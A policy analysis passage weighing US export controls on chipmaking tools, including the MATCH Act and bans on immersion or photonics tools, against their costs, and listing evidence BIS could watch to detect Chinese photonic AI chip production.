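Export controls on chipmaking tools work best before a fab has the tools. After that, a ban can limit spare parts and servicing but can't remove the capacity. China's photonics lines are still small and new. Photonic designs could also improve quickly, and a government that waited for a working cluster before imposing controls would be too late.

Supporters' case for the MATCH Act extends beyond photonics. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would close gaps between American and allied controls, including those on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that it would write existing controls into law, so no president could remove them alone. That would reassure allies that the United States won't abandon restrictions it has asked them to adopt.

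Photonics is a weak reason to ban immersion tools. By the middle estimate, a benchmark cluster would use only about 0.2% of China's mature logic capacity. A ban would mostly restrict chips for cars, phones and screens, at a time when mature-node fabs are nearly full and prices are rising. Existing fabs would stay open, but buyers everywhere would have fewer new ones to order from.

A narrower ban on photonics tools would do less damage but probably achieve little. Two germanium reactor chambers could handle all of the cluster's tensor cores, so a Chinese company would need to obtain very few machines. The tools also make optical links, so a regulator couldn't easily tell which product a reactor was for.

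Lost sales would also hurt American toolmakers. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, told BIS that the industry gets about 70% of its revenue from overseas customers and that companies spend about a fifth of revenue on research. The association represents companies that controls hurt, but lost sales would still leave less money for research. A ban would also push Chinese fabs to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which would weaken later American controls.

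### What regulators could watch

BIS could fix the chip definition with little downside. It could name photonic and analog processors, state that optical multiplications count towards TPP, and specify how to calculate performance density when a chip has no FinFET area. Counting planar area would be simple, but it would lower the calculated density of large photonic dies. A separate TPP limit for all-planar chips would avoid that problem. These changes would not restrict fabs that make car chips.

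BIS would need evidence from several places to identify production inside China, because optical links use many of the same inputs. A cluster would require 36,000 silicon-on-insulator wafers of 300 mm and at least 12 million lasers, but a large order for either could come from a transceiver maker. Large dies would be stronger evidence, because a Lightmatter tensor core is about seven times the size of a typical data-link chip and few other products would need such dies in the hundreds of thousands. BIS would also see orders for 12 nm control dies at foreign foundries, since the foundry rule already requires their designers to seek approval or a licence.

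Technical results would give the earliest warning. The most important would be a Chinese photonic or analog processor that ran a model with billions of weights, used control logic no finer than 28 nm, and delivered several times Lightmatter's compute density of about 0.02 TOPS/mm², counting the control dies. If a foundry then moved that design from trial runs to thousands of wafers a month, the case for controlling the foundry's tools would be much stronger than it was in late 2026.
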